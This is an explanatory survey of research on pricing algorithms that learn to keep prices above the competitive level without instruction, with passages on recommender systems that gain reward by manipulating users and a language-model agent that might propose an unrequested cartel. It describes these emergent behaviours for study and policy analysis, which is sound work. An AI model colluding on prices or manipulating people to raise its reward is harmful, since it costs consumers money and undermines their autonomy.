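# Learning agents that discover collusion or manipulation without being told to

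## What it means for an agent to find collusion or manipulation by itself

A learning agent is a computer program that chooses actions, receives a numerical score for what follows, and shifts towards the actions that scored well. The designer chooses what the score measures, such as profit or a user's approval. The agent learns how to earn it during training, and may do so in ways the designer did not foresee. In experiments going back to 2008, agents with no goal but profit have settled on prices above the competitive level without being instructed to. In other experiments, also without instruction, agents have misled rival traders or learned to manipulate the people whose ratings supplied their score.

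Software already sets many prices. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) cites an estimate that by 2015 algorithms of some kind helped set the prices of about a third of the 1,600 best-selling products on Amazon. It is much less clear how many of those programs learn, and whether any have learned to keep prices up. *Algorithmic Competition* (2023), a paper by OECD staff, reported few known cases and a continuing academic dispute about the size of the threat.

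Some of the dispute is about facts, but a surprising amount is about what "collusion" and "manipulation" mean. Both words were first used to describe people, who can agree to things and intend them. It is not obvious whether a learning agent that consists of a table of numbers can do either.

### How a reward becomes behaviour

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and reward. The agent observes its situation, acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behavior. Nobody shows it the right action. The rule it learns for choosing an action in each situation is called its policy.

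Much of the pricing research uses Q-learning, which keeps everything the agent has learned in a table. Suppose two sellers can each charge one of three prices, and each remembers only what both of them charged in the last round. There are nine possible pairs of past prices, so each agent's table has nine rows, and three columns for the price it could charge now. Every cell holds an estimate of the long-run profit from charging that price in that situation. After each round the agent rewrites the one cell it has just used. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, use this rule:

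new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, a′)]

- Q(s, a) is the table's entry for taking action a in situation s.
- π is the profit the agent has just earned.
- s′ is the situation that comes next, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest entry in that row, which serves as the current estimate of what the future is worth from there.
- δ is the discount factor, a number from 0 up to (but not including) 1 that sets how much next round's money counts today. At 0.95, a euro next round counts as 95 cents now, and a euro the round after that as about 90.
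- α is the learning rate, between 0 and 1. It sets how far one new experience moves the old estimate.

If the cell holds 100, the agent earns 10, the highest entry in the next row is 110, δ is 0.95 and α is 0.15, then the bracket equals 10 + 0.95 × 110 = 114.5. The update moves the cell's value 15 per cent of the way from 100 to 114.5, which is about 102.2.

The formula has no term for a rival, an agreement or a threat. Another seller's price enters as part of the situation, as the weather might, and through its effect on profit.

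An agent that always took the highest entry in the row would never find out what the other prices earn, because a cell changes only when the agent uses it. So designers make the agent explore. In the simplest scheme, called ε-greedy, the agent picks a price at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the highest entry. Calvano and colleagues start ε at 1 and reduce it over time, so the agent chooses entirely at random at first and later almost always takes the highest entry.

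Watkins and Dayan proved in 1992 that Q-learning reaches the best policy for a single agent in a stable environment under certain conditions, chiefly that the agent explores enough. That guarantee no longer holds when two Q-learners share a market, because each is part of the other's environment and keeps changing. No one can guarantee in advance that the pair will settle down, or that either will settle on a good policy, which is why much of the evidence comes from simulation.

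### The competitive price and the monopoly price

The simulated market is usually a repeated game. In each round, all sellers post their prices simultaneously, buyers divide among the sellers, and each seller earns its profit.

The competitive price, which game theorists call the one-shot Nash price, is the one at which no seller could earn more in a single round by changing its own price while the others kept theirs. When the goods are identical and the sellers' costs are equal, this price equals cost, because a seller charging more would lose every customer to a slightly cheaper rival. When buyers see some difference between the goods, each seller can charge somewhat more without losing every customer, so the competitive price is above cost. It is about 47 per cent above cost in the market that Calvano and colleagues simulate, so even a large margin does not prove that competition has failed.

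The monopoly price is the price a single owner of all the sellers would set to maximise their combined profits. In the same simulated market, its markup over cost is about twice that of the competitive price.

These two prices give researchers a scale. Calvano and colleagues place the agents' results on it with a measure they call the profit gain:

profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

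Profit gain measures where agents' average profit falls on a scale from zero (competition) to one (full monopoly). If each seller would earn 5 a round at the competitive price and 10 at the monopoly price, agents that average 8.5 have a profit gain of 3.5 ÷ 5, or 0.7. Small positive values may not indicate collusion, because the agents choose from a finite list of prices. If the competitive price falls between two entries on that list, rounding up alone can produce a profit gain of about 0.12 in Calvano and colleagues' set-up.

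### Why patience can hold a price up

In a single round, a seller whose rival charges the monopoly price earns more by undercutting. Repeated rounds can make undercutting unprofitable. Suppose two sellers each earn 10 a round while both charge the monopoly price. If one undercuts, it earns 15 in that round. The other then switches permanently to the competitive price, and both earn 5 a round.

Staying high for ever is worth 10 + 10δ + 10δ² + …, which adds up to 10/(1 − δ). Undercutting is worth 15 + 5δ + 5δ² + …, or 15 + 5δ/(1 − δ). The high price holds if

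10/(1 − δ) ≥ 15 + 5δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 10 ≥ 15 − 10δ, so δ must be at least 0.5.

Undercutting gains a seller 5 today and loses 5 in every later round. At a discount factor of 0.5, the discounted losses add up to exactly today's gain. At 0.4, keeping the price high is worth about 16.7 and undercutting about 18.3, so a seller would undercut. At 0.95, the figures are 200 and 110, so a seller would keep the price high.

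Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, analyze a more extreme case, where the undercutter takes the whole market for one round and nobody earns anything afterwards. With two sellers the threshold is again one half. With n sellers it is 1 − 1/n, so a third seller raises it to about 0.67, because each seller has a smaller share of the collusive profit to lose and more to gain by undercutting. They add that retaliating must be in the other sellers' interest once someone has undercut, or the threat is not credible.

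This arithmetic shows only that a high price can last once sellers are charging it. Ivaldi and colleagues concede that theory offers little guidance on whether a given industry will reach such an arrangement, or which of the many possible ones it would reach. Researchers built the pricing experiments to test whether blind trial and error can reach one.

### High prices, tacit collusion and explicit collusion

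A supracompetitive price is any price above the competitive one, whatever the cause. Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, gives the example of a firm that lobbies the government for a price floor. Prices go up, but the sellers are not making each other keep them high. Chica, Guo and Lerman (2025), in *Learning to Charge More*, prove that Q-learners can also get stuck at a high price because they never try undercutting during exploration and so never learn that it is profitable. They can just as well get stuck at the competitive price by the same accident.

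Tacit collusion is narrower. Sellers keep prices high without communicating because each expects the others to respond to a price cut by lowering their own prices. Harrington defines collusion as this kind of reward-punishment scheme, in which rivals keep charging high prices as long as a seller does the same and punish it with lower prices when it stops. The equivalent for a Q-learner, which doesn't expect anything in the ordinary sense, is a table in which undercutting has a low value because low prices followed it in past rounds.

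Explicit collusion also involves an agreement, which the OECD's *Algorithms and Collusion* defines as written or oral. Two hotel owners collude explicitly if they agree on their rates over dinner. They collude tacitly if each notices that the other matches every discount and therefore stops discounting. Their guests may pay the same in both cases, but competition law generally prohibits only the explicit agreement.

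Some researchers do not accept Harrington's test for software. In *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2026) adopt a definition under which persistent supracompetitive outcomes count as algorithmic collusion if learning algorithms produce them "without human design to do so". They argue, following Abada and co-authors, that high prices hurt buyers whatever kind of policy produces them.

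Calling every price above the competitive level collusion groups together situations that call for different responses. An agent that has missed a profitable price cut is earning less than it could, and Calvano and colleagues expect firms to discard software that makes bad mistakes. Two agents whose policies punish price cuts are each doing about as well as they can against the other, so neither owner has a reason to switch. The loose definition can also include a seller that has done nothing unusual. *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'* (Hartline, 2026) discusses a market in which one seller draws its prices from a fixed distribution and the other learns the best reply. Both earn far more than they would under competition. Hartline calls this outcome non-competitive but not collusive, because collusion takes at least two sellers and the second has behaved exactly as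 a good pricing program should. It is safer to call a price supracompetitive, rather than collusive, until someone has shown what happens after a price cut.

### Manipulation

Manipulation means gaining by distorting what others believe or prefer, or the prices they face, rather than by serving them. In spoofing, for example, a trader places orders they intend to cancel, so that others see demand that isn't there. A salesperson who invents a deadline is also manipulating the customer.

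People disagree about what counts as manipulation, even between humans. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) sort existing definitions by how they treat incentives, intent, covertness and harm. An incentive exists when influencing people raises the agent's reward in training. Their example is a video recommender rewarded for engagement, which may earn more reward by steering someone into a very long series, because people dislike abandoning something they have already watched for hours. How far ahead the agent optimises matters here, much as it does in pricing. No recommender can make a person addicted in one step, but one that optimises over many steps could try. An agent with an incentive to manipulate may still never act on it if it has too little data or training.

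Intent is a difficult criterion to apply. Carroll and colleagues say a system intends a behaviour if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective, and they take no position on whether it has a mind. This is meant to separate an agent that misleads by chance from one that does it systematically because it works. One definition they review requires that the system had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause it, and stood to benefit. Foresight is hard to establish in a Q-table, which contains no explicit model of the world. Another approach, which looks more practical, is to change how the agent's actions affect people and see whether its policy adapts to keep the influence.

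Manipulation is usually distinguished from persuasion by its covertness, since a person who hears an argument generally knows that someone is trying to change their mind. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), a paper on how European law should define AI manipulation, treats covertness as a good proxy that can backfire if regulators rely on it alone. An invented deadline, for instance, may work even on a customer who half suspects it is invented. Harm is also difficult to use as a test, because people's beliefs and tastes change anyway, often for the better, and a news recommender that leaves its readers better informed has changed their beliefs too. Calling the change harmful requires some idea of how those readers would have turned out without the recommender.

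### What "without being told" covers

An agent has found collusion or manipulation without being told to when it adds the conduct itself, and the conduct appears nowhere in the instructions (if it reads any), reward, available actions or training setting that its designers gave it. The available actions matter because a program that can only post prices, for example, can't write to a competitor. The training setting includes what the agent observes and remembers, whom it plays against, how long it trains and, for a language model, the enormous body of human text it learned from before anyone gave it a task.

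Calvano and colleagues' agents meet that standard. They had profit as a reward, a list of prices, and a memory of the last round. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) emphasises that nobody supplied the reward-punishment scheme as an input or coded it in. But the designers did supply more than a goal. An agent with no memory cannot punish a price cut, and future punishment does not deter an agent with a discount factor of zero. When Calvano and colleagues removed either the memory or the weight on future profit, only modest profit gains remained. Neither feature is an instruction to collude, but the agents could not have sustained collusion without both.

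This standard is harder to apply to language models. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system can pick up manipulative behaviour by imitating the human text it trains on, even if nothing in its objective favours manipulation. A language model agent might therefore propose a cartel that nobody asked for without having discovered price-fixing the way a Q-learner does. The Q-learner starts from a table with no strategy in it and learns to punish rivals for cutting prices.

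The same questions apply to each case, whether it concerns petrol stations or chatbots: what the designers specified, what the agent learned, whom the conduct harmed, and what any human intended. The answer to one does not settle the others. Harrington imagines two managers who each buy a learning program to set prices. Neither knows about the other's purchase or understands much about how the program works. Profits dip at first, then rise as prices climb, and each manager is pleased and keeps the program. The programs have learned collusive pricing rules and buyers are paying more, though neither manager meant to restrain competition. If one of them then works out why profits rose and keeps the program for that reason, the answer about intent changes, even though the software behaves exactly as before.

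## Two pricing algorithms that learned to keep prices high

Much of the debate about pricing software goes back to a simulation in which Calvano and colleagues put two Q-learning sellers into an artificial market and let them play until their behaviour stopped changing. Waltman and Kaymak had already reported in 2008 that Q-learners choosing how much to produce kept output below the competitive level, which raises prices. But output fell even further when the agents had no memory and gave no weight to future profit. Such agents can't sustain collusion, so they had probably learned badly. Calvano and colleagues therefore examined the learned policies as well as the prices.

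### The market and the learners

The sellers offer similar but not identical goods, which cost 1 per unit to make. Each buyer picks one seller or goes without. The share of buyers who choose seller 1 depends on both prices, p₁ and p₂:

share of seller 1 = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) ÷ [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

Economists call this logit demand. The 2 is the quality of the goods, and the 0.25 is how different the goods seem to buyers (if it were smaller, more buyers would choose the cheaper seller). The final 1 represents the option of buying nothing.

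The competitive price in this market is 1.473 and the monopoly price is 1.925, according to *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023), which reuses the set-up. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) gives the same two benchmarks.

When both sellers charge the competitive price, each serves 47 per cent of buyers and earns 0.223 per potential buyer. When both charge the monopoly price, each serves only 36 per cent but earns 0.337. If one seller cuts its price to about 1.66 while the other stays at the monopoly price, it serves 62 per cent of buyers and earns 0.412 in that round, so each has a short-term incentive to undercut. If the rival responded by charging the competitive price for ever, a discount factor of about 0.4 would be enough to make undercutting unprofitable overall, and the agents' discount factor is 0.95.

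Each agent chooses from 15 evenly spaced prices between 1.43 and 1.97. It observes its own profit and remembers the two prices from the last round, so its table has 3,375 cells, one for each price in each of the 225 possible situations. The agent isn't given the demand formula, but Calvano and colleagues use the formula to fill its starting table with what each price would earn against a rival choosing at random. This seems not to matter much, since the profit gain stayed well above 0.7 with every other starting table they tried.

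In the main experiment the learning rate is 0.15. After t rounds, an agent picks a random price with probability e^(−βt), where β = 0.000004, so agents still choose at random 67 per cent of the time after 100,000 rounds and about 2 per cent of the time after a million. Random exploration alone visits each cell about 20 times. Calvano and colleagues also tried 100 values of the learning rate with 100 values of β, to check that the result did not depend on a lucky choice. Each experiment consisted of 1,000 runs.

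A run ended when neither agent's preferred price had changed in any of the 225 situations for 100,000 rounds in a row. Nearly all runs met this condition. They took from about 400,000 rounds to several million, depending on how much the agents explored. At the middle settings, the average was 850,000.

### How high prices went

The average profit gain was 0.85 in the main experiment and between 0.7 and 0.9 across all settings. Prices were almost always above the competitive level but rarely as high as the monopoly price.

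The pricing pattern varied a lot from run to run. The two agents started out identical, but they ended up charging the same constant price in only 28 per cent of runs. In another 37 per cent, each settled on a different constant price, and in the rest, prices moved in a repeating cycle, usually of two rounds. In about half the runs, each agent's policy was an exact best reply to the other's along the path they followed. The others were close, and the average loss from imperfect play was 0.2 per cent. So the high prices do not depend on either seller missing a large, easy profit.

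Calvano and colleagues then made the market less convenient for collusion, changing one thing at a time.

| Market | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| Two identical sellers | 0.85 |
| Three sellers | 0.64 |
| Four sellers | 0.56 |
| Two sellers, one with a cost of 0.25 instead of 1 | 0.71 |
| Two sellers, large random swings in demand | 0.70 |
| Two sellers, 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 0.70 |
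| One seller entering and leaving at random | below 0.60 |

Profit gain falls with more sellers partly because the algorithms learn less well. A third seller brings the table to about 50,000 cells and a fourth to more than 750,000, while the amount of exploration stays the same. When Calvano and colleagues gave three sellers more exploration and a lower learning rate, the profit gain rose to nearly 0.75.

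Random entry and exit weakened the collusion result the most. Fewer than a tenth of those runs ended with both agents playing best replies, and price cuts were often profitable. This makes the headline result somewhat harder to apply to real markets, where competitors also enter and leave.

### Forcing a price cut

Calvano and colleagues could test directly whether undercutting would have been profitable, because a trained Q-learner's policy is a list of what it would do in every situation.

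1. Take a pair of agents that has finished learning and freeze both policies.
2. Start from the prices the pair has settled on.
3. For one round, override one agent and make it charge whatever price would earn most in that round against its rival's current price.
4. Return control to its frozen policy, and record both sellers' prices until they settle again.
5. Compare the undercutter's discounted profit with what it would have earned had nobody interfered.

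Suppose both sellers have settled on 1.78, the most common shared price, and one is then forced to cut its price. In the next round, the other lowers its own by about 13 per cent, to roughly 1.54. This is still above the competitive price, so the response is milder than it could be. Prices then climb back, usually within five to seven rounds. The seller that cut first gains in the first round but loses more in the following ones, ending up 3 to 4 per cent worse off. The cut was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of the 1,000 runs.

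It is hard to believe that prices simply drift back to their earlier level after a cut, because even a small cut makes them fall further first. If the override lowers one seller's price only from 1.78 to 1.74, both sellers charge about 1.55 in the next round. Even the undercutter's own policy lowers its price further, though its rival's last price was still high.

The policies never involved permanent retaliation, the standard threat in textbook models. Calvano and colleagues think exploration explains this. An agent that explores will eventually undercut its rival by accident, and a pair that retaliated permanently would then stay at low prices. In 92 per cent of runs, the frozen policies led back to the usual prices from all 225 possible starting points.

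Calvano and colleagues concluded that the agents had learned genuine tacit collusion, though usually with prices below the monopoly level. They called their experiment a proof of concept but thought the finding "should probably ring an alarm bell" for competition policy. The test shows that in nearly all the trained pairs, an agent that cut its price met a costly response from its rival. Researchers still disagree about whether the agents learned that response as a deterrent.

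### Sellers who take turns

Calvano and colleagues' sellers set prices simultaneously. Klein (2021), in *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, instead had two Q-learners take turns setting prices, reasoning that competing programs are unlikely to update at exactly the same moment. Each price lasts two rounds, and an agent choosing a new one observes only its rival's current price.

In this simpler market, the goods cost nothing to make and are identical, so the cheaper seller gets every customer. The sellers choose from seven prices between 0 and 1. At the monopoly price of 0.5, each would earn 0.125 a round. Klein's competitive benchmark is a cycle in which the sellers undercut each other step by step until one raises its price again, and each earns about 0.061. Comparing profits with this benchmark is a stricter test than comparing them with zero.

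Out of 1,000 runs of 500,000 rounds each, 667 ended with profits above that benchmark and each agent playing a best reply to the other. In 241 of them, both agents charged the monopoly price. When Klein forced a price cut in those 241 runs, the result was similar to that of Calvano and colleagues: prices spiralled down, the undercutter lost money overall, and the monopoly price returned after a few rounds.

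With 25 possible prices, however, almost no runs ended with both agents playing best replies. Prices typically fell gradually and then jumped, repeatedly, and the same agent always made the jump. A seller that raises its price can lose customers to the other, which can stay just below it, so one agent did well out of the cycle while the other could have done better with a different policy. Average profits stayed above the benchmark, so the cycles were supracompetitive, but they were not collusive equilibria under Klein's definition, which requires that neither agent could improve its policy.

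Calvano and colleagues questioned the turn-taking model in response to an earlier version of Klein's work. Software can change prices very quickly, so it may be wrong to assume that a seller must keep the same price for two rounds, and that restriction may itself make coordination easier. Neither timing rule is obviously right for real shops, but the result at least doesn't depend entirely on simultaneous pricing.

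### Compared with people

Human sellers can also collude tacitly, so the practical worry is whether software does it more. Calvano and colleagues note that in older laboratory experiments, people often colluded in pairs, rarely in groups of three and almost never in groups of four. Four Q-learners reached a profit gain of 0.56, which looks high by comparison, although groups of three or four people have reached similar levels in some later experiments. Klein found that Q-learners in the turn-taking market did no better than human subjects in an earlier experiment.

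These comparisons are mostly between separate markets. The economist Tobias Werner instead put people and trained Q-learners in the same market and varied how many of the sellers were algorithms. With two sellers, prices tended to rise with the number of algorithms. With three, the pattern was less clear, and algorithms weakened competition mainly when they were in the majority and the human sellers were inexperienced. Replacing people with software can therefore make a market less competitive, but the size of the effect depends on the remaining sellers.

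### Is the learning too slow to matter?

Running 850,000 rounds takes 97 years if prices change once an hour and about eight years if they change every five minutes. A firm cannot make the rounds as short as it likes, because buyers need time to react to a new price before the agent can learn from the resulting profit.

Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, in *Artificial Collusion*, argue that Q-learners reach collusive equilibria only on timescales that are irrelevant to the firm's objective. With a discount factor of 0.95 a round, profit 100 rounds away is worth less than 1 per cent of profit today, so a firm that discounted the future at that rate would care about the long initial stretch of random pricing, not what its software had learned after half a million rounds. They also object that the simulations commit both competitors to the same algorithm. A firm free to choose might prefer a program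 that exploits its rival's Q-learner while that learner is still exploring.

A broader version of this scepticism was common at the time. Dorner's *Algorithmic collusion* (2021) argued that simple simulated markets let researchers use simple algorithms and avoid many of the problems practitioners face in real applications. Dorner cited the economist Ulrich Schwalbe, who had concluded in 2018 that algorithmic collusion was much harder to achieve than legal scholars often assumed.

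Calvano and colleagues acknowledged that the speed of learning was an open problem, but offered some partial answers. Profits start rising well before learning finishes. A firm could also train its software in a simulation, where a whole run takes a few seconds of computing time, before putting it on the market. But the agent would then face a rival it hadn't trained with. When they paired trained agents with new partners, the profit gain dropped from 0.85 to about 0.2, so most of what an agent had learned was specific to its old partner. The gain then recovered to somewhat below its old level in less than a tenth of the original training time, so pre-training helps, even though it doesn't produce an agent that can collude with a new rival from the first day.

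They also suggested that better algorithms would learn faster. An agent using a Q-table that finds 1.78 is a good price learns nothing about 1.74. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) tested a newer method, soft actor-critic, in the same market. It uses one neural network to estimate what each price is worth and another to choose the price. Each update also shifts the estimates for nearby prices, and the agent learns to explore more where it is less certain. Frick's agents maximise average profit, so there is no need to pick a discount factor for very short rounds.

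The agents reached prices above the competitive level within 50,000 rounds, or a bit under six years at one round an hour. They learned far faster than Q-learning agents, but that is still a long time for a firm to wait.

The prices were also much lower. Profit gains ranged from 0.1 to 0.6 across 100 runs and averaged about 0.3, roughly what both sellers would earn at a steady price of 1.56. Two sellers picking prices at random from the permitted range would average 0.4. With three sellers, the average gain was about 0.25. With four, punishments took about 100,000 rounds to become strong enough to deter many price cuts.

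Frick then repeated the forced price cut for each seller in each run. Only 36 per cent of the cuts were unprofitable, compared with more than 95 per cent for Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners. After an unprofitable cut, the rival lowered its price for a round, and then the two sellers raised their prices again in small steps, matching each other as they went.

The 36 per cent does not measure how many agents had learned to collude. The figure was 41 per cent after only 10,000 rounds, when prices were still close to the competitive level, presumably because undercutting would have gained a seller little at that point whatever its rival did. On the other hand, the sellers that failed the test missed little profit, because the profitable cuts were typically worth only hundredths of a per cent.

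Frick's result only partly answers the objection about speed. A standard modern method can learn in years, instead of decades, to deter undercutting by punishing it, but only some of the time, and in a market with identical sellers, steady demand and no new entrants. Frick also tried proximal policy optimisation, which reached profit gains above 0.8 in around 5,000 rounds, or seven months of hourly pricing. Those agents charged high prices regardless of what their rival did, so a competitor could have undercut them in every round and kept the extra profit.

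## Why the prices rose: learned threats or failed learning

Calvano and colleagues took the response to a forced price cut as a sign that their agents had learned to punish undercutting. A less impressive explanation is that the agents never learned how to undercut profitably. If so, high prices should last only until one seller learns how. A credible threat of punishment should keep prices high even after one seller gets better software, because undercutting would not pay.

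### An audit of the frozen policies

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners in the same simulated market and then froze their policies. Prices averaged 1.78, about two thirds of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. The original test, which forces one agent to cut its price for one round, reproduced the original result. The rival lowered its price in 1,013 of the 1,024 pairs, and the cut was unprofitable in 946 (92 per cent). On average, the undercutter gained 0.035 in the round of the cut and lost 0.208 afterwards.

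In that test, the undercutter goes back to its old policy after one round. A seller trying to make money has no reason to do that, so Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also computed the most profitable plan against a frozen rival. They could do this exactly because a frozen rival has one fixed reply to each of the 225 possible pairs of last prices. The best plan earned 17.5 per cent more, on average, than the policy the agent had learned. Only 124 of the 2,048 agents were already earning as much as they could, and only one pair contained two such agents.

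A price cut that is unprofitable on its own can still be profitable as the first step of a longer plan. The agents rarely encountered the situations that follow a price cut, so their tables hold poor estimates for them, and a seller that chooses better prices in those rounds can earn more overall.

This seems to contradict Calvano and colleagues, who found that their agents lost only 0.2 per cent through imperfect play. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso read that figure as the loss from not making a single price change on the usual path, after which the agents would resume their old policy. If so, both results can be right. Some of the gap also comes from their own training, which ran for a fixed two million rounds with regular restarts. When they retrained five pairs under Calvano and colleagues' stopping rule, the gain from the best plan fell to 10.4 per cent. Five pairs is a small sample, but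 the result suggests that the missed profit is smaller than the headline figure and still substantial.

Several further tests on the frozen policies also count against a learned threat:

- **Raising a price.** When one agent had to raise its price to the monopoly level, its rival cut its own to about 1.51 in 960 pairs. Epivent and Lambin had already found that price rises set off the same price wars as price cuts. In theory a punishment rule may respond to any departure from the usual prices, but it is an odd way to run a cartel.
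- **Returning to high prices.** In 914 pairs, all 225 situations led back to the same price or cycle, so prices would have recovered after any disturbance. Even pairs with random tables returned to their earlier prices 70 per cent of the time, though they took about 14 rounds instead of five.
- **Facing a real punisher.** Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote a rival that would charge a high price for ever, but would switch permanently to the competitive price after one cut. Within four rounds, 77 per cent of the agents had undercut it.
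- **Writing the rule by hand.** A genuine punishment rule fits in the same table, so the agents' one-round memory does not explain its absence.

Prices also fell when agents from different runs were paired with each other. Across 2,000 such pairings, with learning switched off, the average price dropped from 0.67 of the way to the monopoly price to 0.13. Calvano and colleagues had seen a similar fall when they re-paired agents that could still learn. If an agent had learned a general rule for punishing undercutters, the rule should still have worked to some extent against a new rival.

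The agents do respond to a price cut, and their response makes a single cut costly, but it does not make undercutting unprofitable in general, as economists require of a threat. The response may still protect high prices in practice, because no seller in a real market has a copy of its rival's policy to plan against, and an agent learning by trial and error would mostly incur losses before it found a profitable way to undercut. But Lopes de Moraes and De Losso make a good case that these prices last mainly because the agents stopped experimenting before they found anything better.

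### Too little exploration

Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, had suspected something similar in a different market. Their agents buy, store and sell a good, and the paper applies this model to battery operators. Each agent sees only past market prices and its own payoffs. The agents quickly settled on decisions that looked collusive, which the paper traced to imperfect exploration rather than clever strategy. Part of the evidence, as Dorner reports it, is that prices became more competitive when Abada and Lambin tilted the agents' exploration towards competitive actions.

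Chica and colleagues prove that Q-learners can get stuck at a high price, which is the purest example of the same mistake. They put a lower bound on the probability of this outcome by considering one path, on which every seller happens to charge the high price in every round of experimentation. Since no seller undercuts on that path, no seller ever punishes another. They also show that other learned tables do produce punishment, including some in which a single price cut leads to permanently low prices and the threat is credible. Q-learning can therefore lead to high prices with or without punishment, and we can't tell which has happened from a high price alone.

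If poor learning causes the high prices, better algorithms should lower them. In *Collusion by mistake*, Lambin, Abada and Tchakarov ran simulations in which some more sophisticated algorithms exploited the ones that appeared to collude. They conclude that progress in algorithms may sometimes reduce the problem.

### Estimates that go wrong together

Agents that never stop exploring can still be misled if their estimates go wrong at the same time. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, study Q-learners with no memory. Each stores nothing but one estimate per action, so it cannot respond to what its rival did last round.

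Two players each have two dollars. They can put the money in a shared pool, which grows by a factor g and is then split equally, or keep it. With g at 1.8, one player's payoffs are:

| | Rival contributes | Rival keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Contribute | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| Keep | 3.8 | 2.0 |

Contributing is like charging a high price, and keeping is like undercutting. Keeping earns more whatever the rival does, so a player who knew the payoffs and cared only about money would keep if the game lasted only one round.

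Two learners can still end up contributing. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose they ignore future profit and have the same estimates. The learning rate is 0.05.

1. Both have been contributing, and each estimates that contributing is worth 3.50. Occasional experiments with keeping have earned 3.8, and have just pushed the estimate for keeping up to 3.52. Both agents switch to keeping.
2. Both now earn 2. The estimate for keeping falls to 3.52 + 0.05 × (2 − 3.52) = 3.444. The estimate for contributing is still 3.50, because neither agent has used it.
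3. Contributing has the higher estimate again, so both go back to it and earn 3.6.
4. The estimate for keeping recovers only when one agent experiments alone and earns 3.8. If contributing stays at about 3.50, four such experiments are enough, taking the estimate to 3.462, 3.479, 3.495 and 3.510. An agent that explores 10 per cent of the time tries keeping by chance in about one round in 20, so this takes around 80 rounds. Then the cycle repeats.

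The agents cooperate for about 80 rounds for every round in which they compete. Banchio and Mantegazza's formula for the long run gives almost the same result for these settings, with cooperation preferred about 99 per cent of the time. They call the effect spontaneous coupling. When one agent stops cooperating, the other soon follows, and both then learn that competing earns them little. Neither keeps a good estimate of what it would earn by competing while the other cooperates.

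More exploration fixes this, but the agents may need a lot of it. In Banchio and Mantegazza's approximation, the agents always end up competing if the share of random choices is at least 1 − √((2 − g)/g). That share is 18 per cent of rounds when g is 1.2 and 67 per cent when g is 1.8, and few firms would tolerate the higher rate in a program that sets their prices. Below the threshold, the outcome depends on the starting estimates. A fix that needs less exploration is to update every action's estimate at the same speed, for instance by calculating what the unused action would have earned. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that agents which learn this way avoid the trap.

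### Experiments that coincide

In spontaneous coupling, the agents experiment independently and only their estimates become linked. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021) found a case in which the experiments themselves line up. Their sellers use an algorithm called Upper Confidence Bound (UCB), which adds a bonus to the average profit from each price and picks the price with the highest total, without any randomness. The bonus is bigger for prices the seller has tried less often.

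Two identical UCB programs in a market with little noise tend to test the same price in the same round. Each learns what a low price earns when its rival's price is also low, but never what it would earn by undercutting, so high prices look more profitable than they are.

This route to higher prices is fragile. When Bichler and colleagues paired UCB with a different algorithm, prices ended at or close to the competitive level. Even when both sellers used UCB, results varied a great deal from run to run, and prices were much lower with more than three sellers.

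### Keeping the same rival

Spontaneous coupling implies that two learners have to keep meeting. *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (Arslan, Kim and Xiao, 2026) tested this in a randomised experiment with a preregistered main hypothesis. Four agents either kept the same partner throughout or changed partners at random about every 50 rounds. Each agent had a small language model attached, but a Q-table set its price.

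Keeping the same partner raised average profit over training by 0.27 on the scale from competition to monopoly (95 per cent confidence interval 0.20 to 0.35). Profit was higher with the same partner in all 20 pairs of runs, and in all 25 further repetitions with an ordinary Q-learner.

In half the conditions, the agents could not see their rival's prices, so they could not punish a price cut. Final prices rose about as much as in the other conditions. For these agents, the effect on profit was still 0.52 at the end of training, whereas among agents that could see each other's prices it had shrunk enough that chance could explain it. Arslan and colleagues chose this comparison after seeing the data, so it deserves less weight than the main result, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that high prices always need a threat.

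Arslan and colleagues also identified a flaw in using a forced price cut to test for learned punishment. A seller that cares only about this round's profit will usually lower its price after its rival does, because that is now the best price to charge. They calculated how such a seller would have responded, and found that this accounts for a third to a half of the apparent punishment in the cases where the responding seller could see the cut. Once they subtracted it, their test for learned punishment was inconclusive. They had expected only about an even chance of detecting an effect, so the result does not rule punishment out.

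The researchers are cautious about the cause. They chose spontaneous coupling as a candidate after seeing most of the data, then used it to make new predictions. About half of those predictions were correct in direction.

### High prices with no threat and no mistake

In all these cases, at least one agent has missed a better option. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) shows that prices can also stay high when neither seller has missed one.

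Suppose two sellers offer identical goods that cost nothing to make, and a buyer who will pay up to 1 always picks the cheaper one. Competition would push the price almost to zero. But suppose seller A draws a random price between 0 and 1 every round, whatever happens. Seller B uses a learning algorithm with a no-regret guarantee, meaning that in the long run it does at least as well as the best single price would have done.

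If B charges p, it makes the sale with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average. The best price is 0.5, which earns 0.25. A makes the sale in the other half of rounds, when its price is below 0.5 and averages 0.25, so A earns 0.125. The buyer pays 0.375 on average. B has learned the best price, and A is incapable of making threats.

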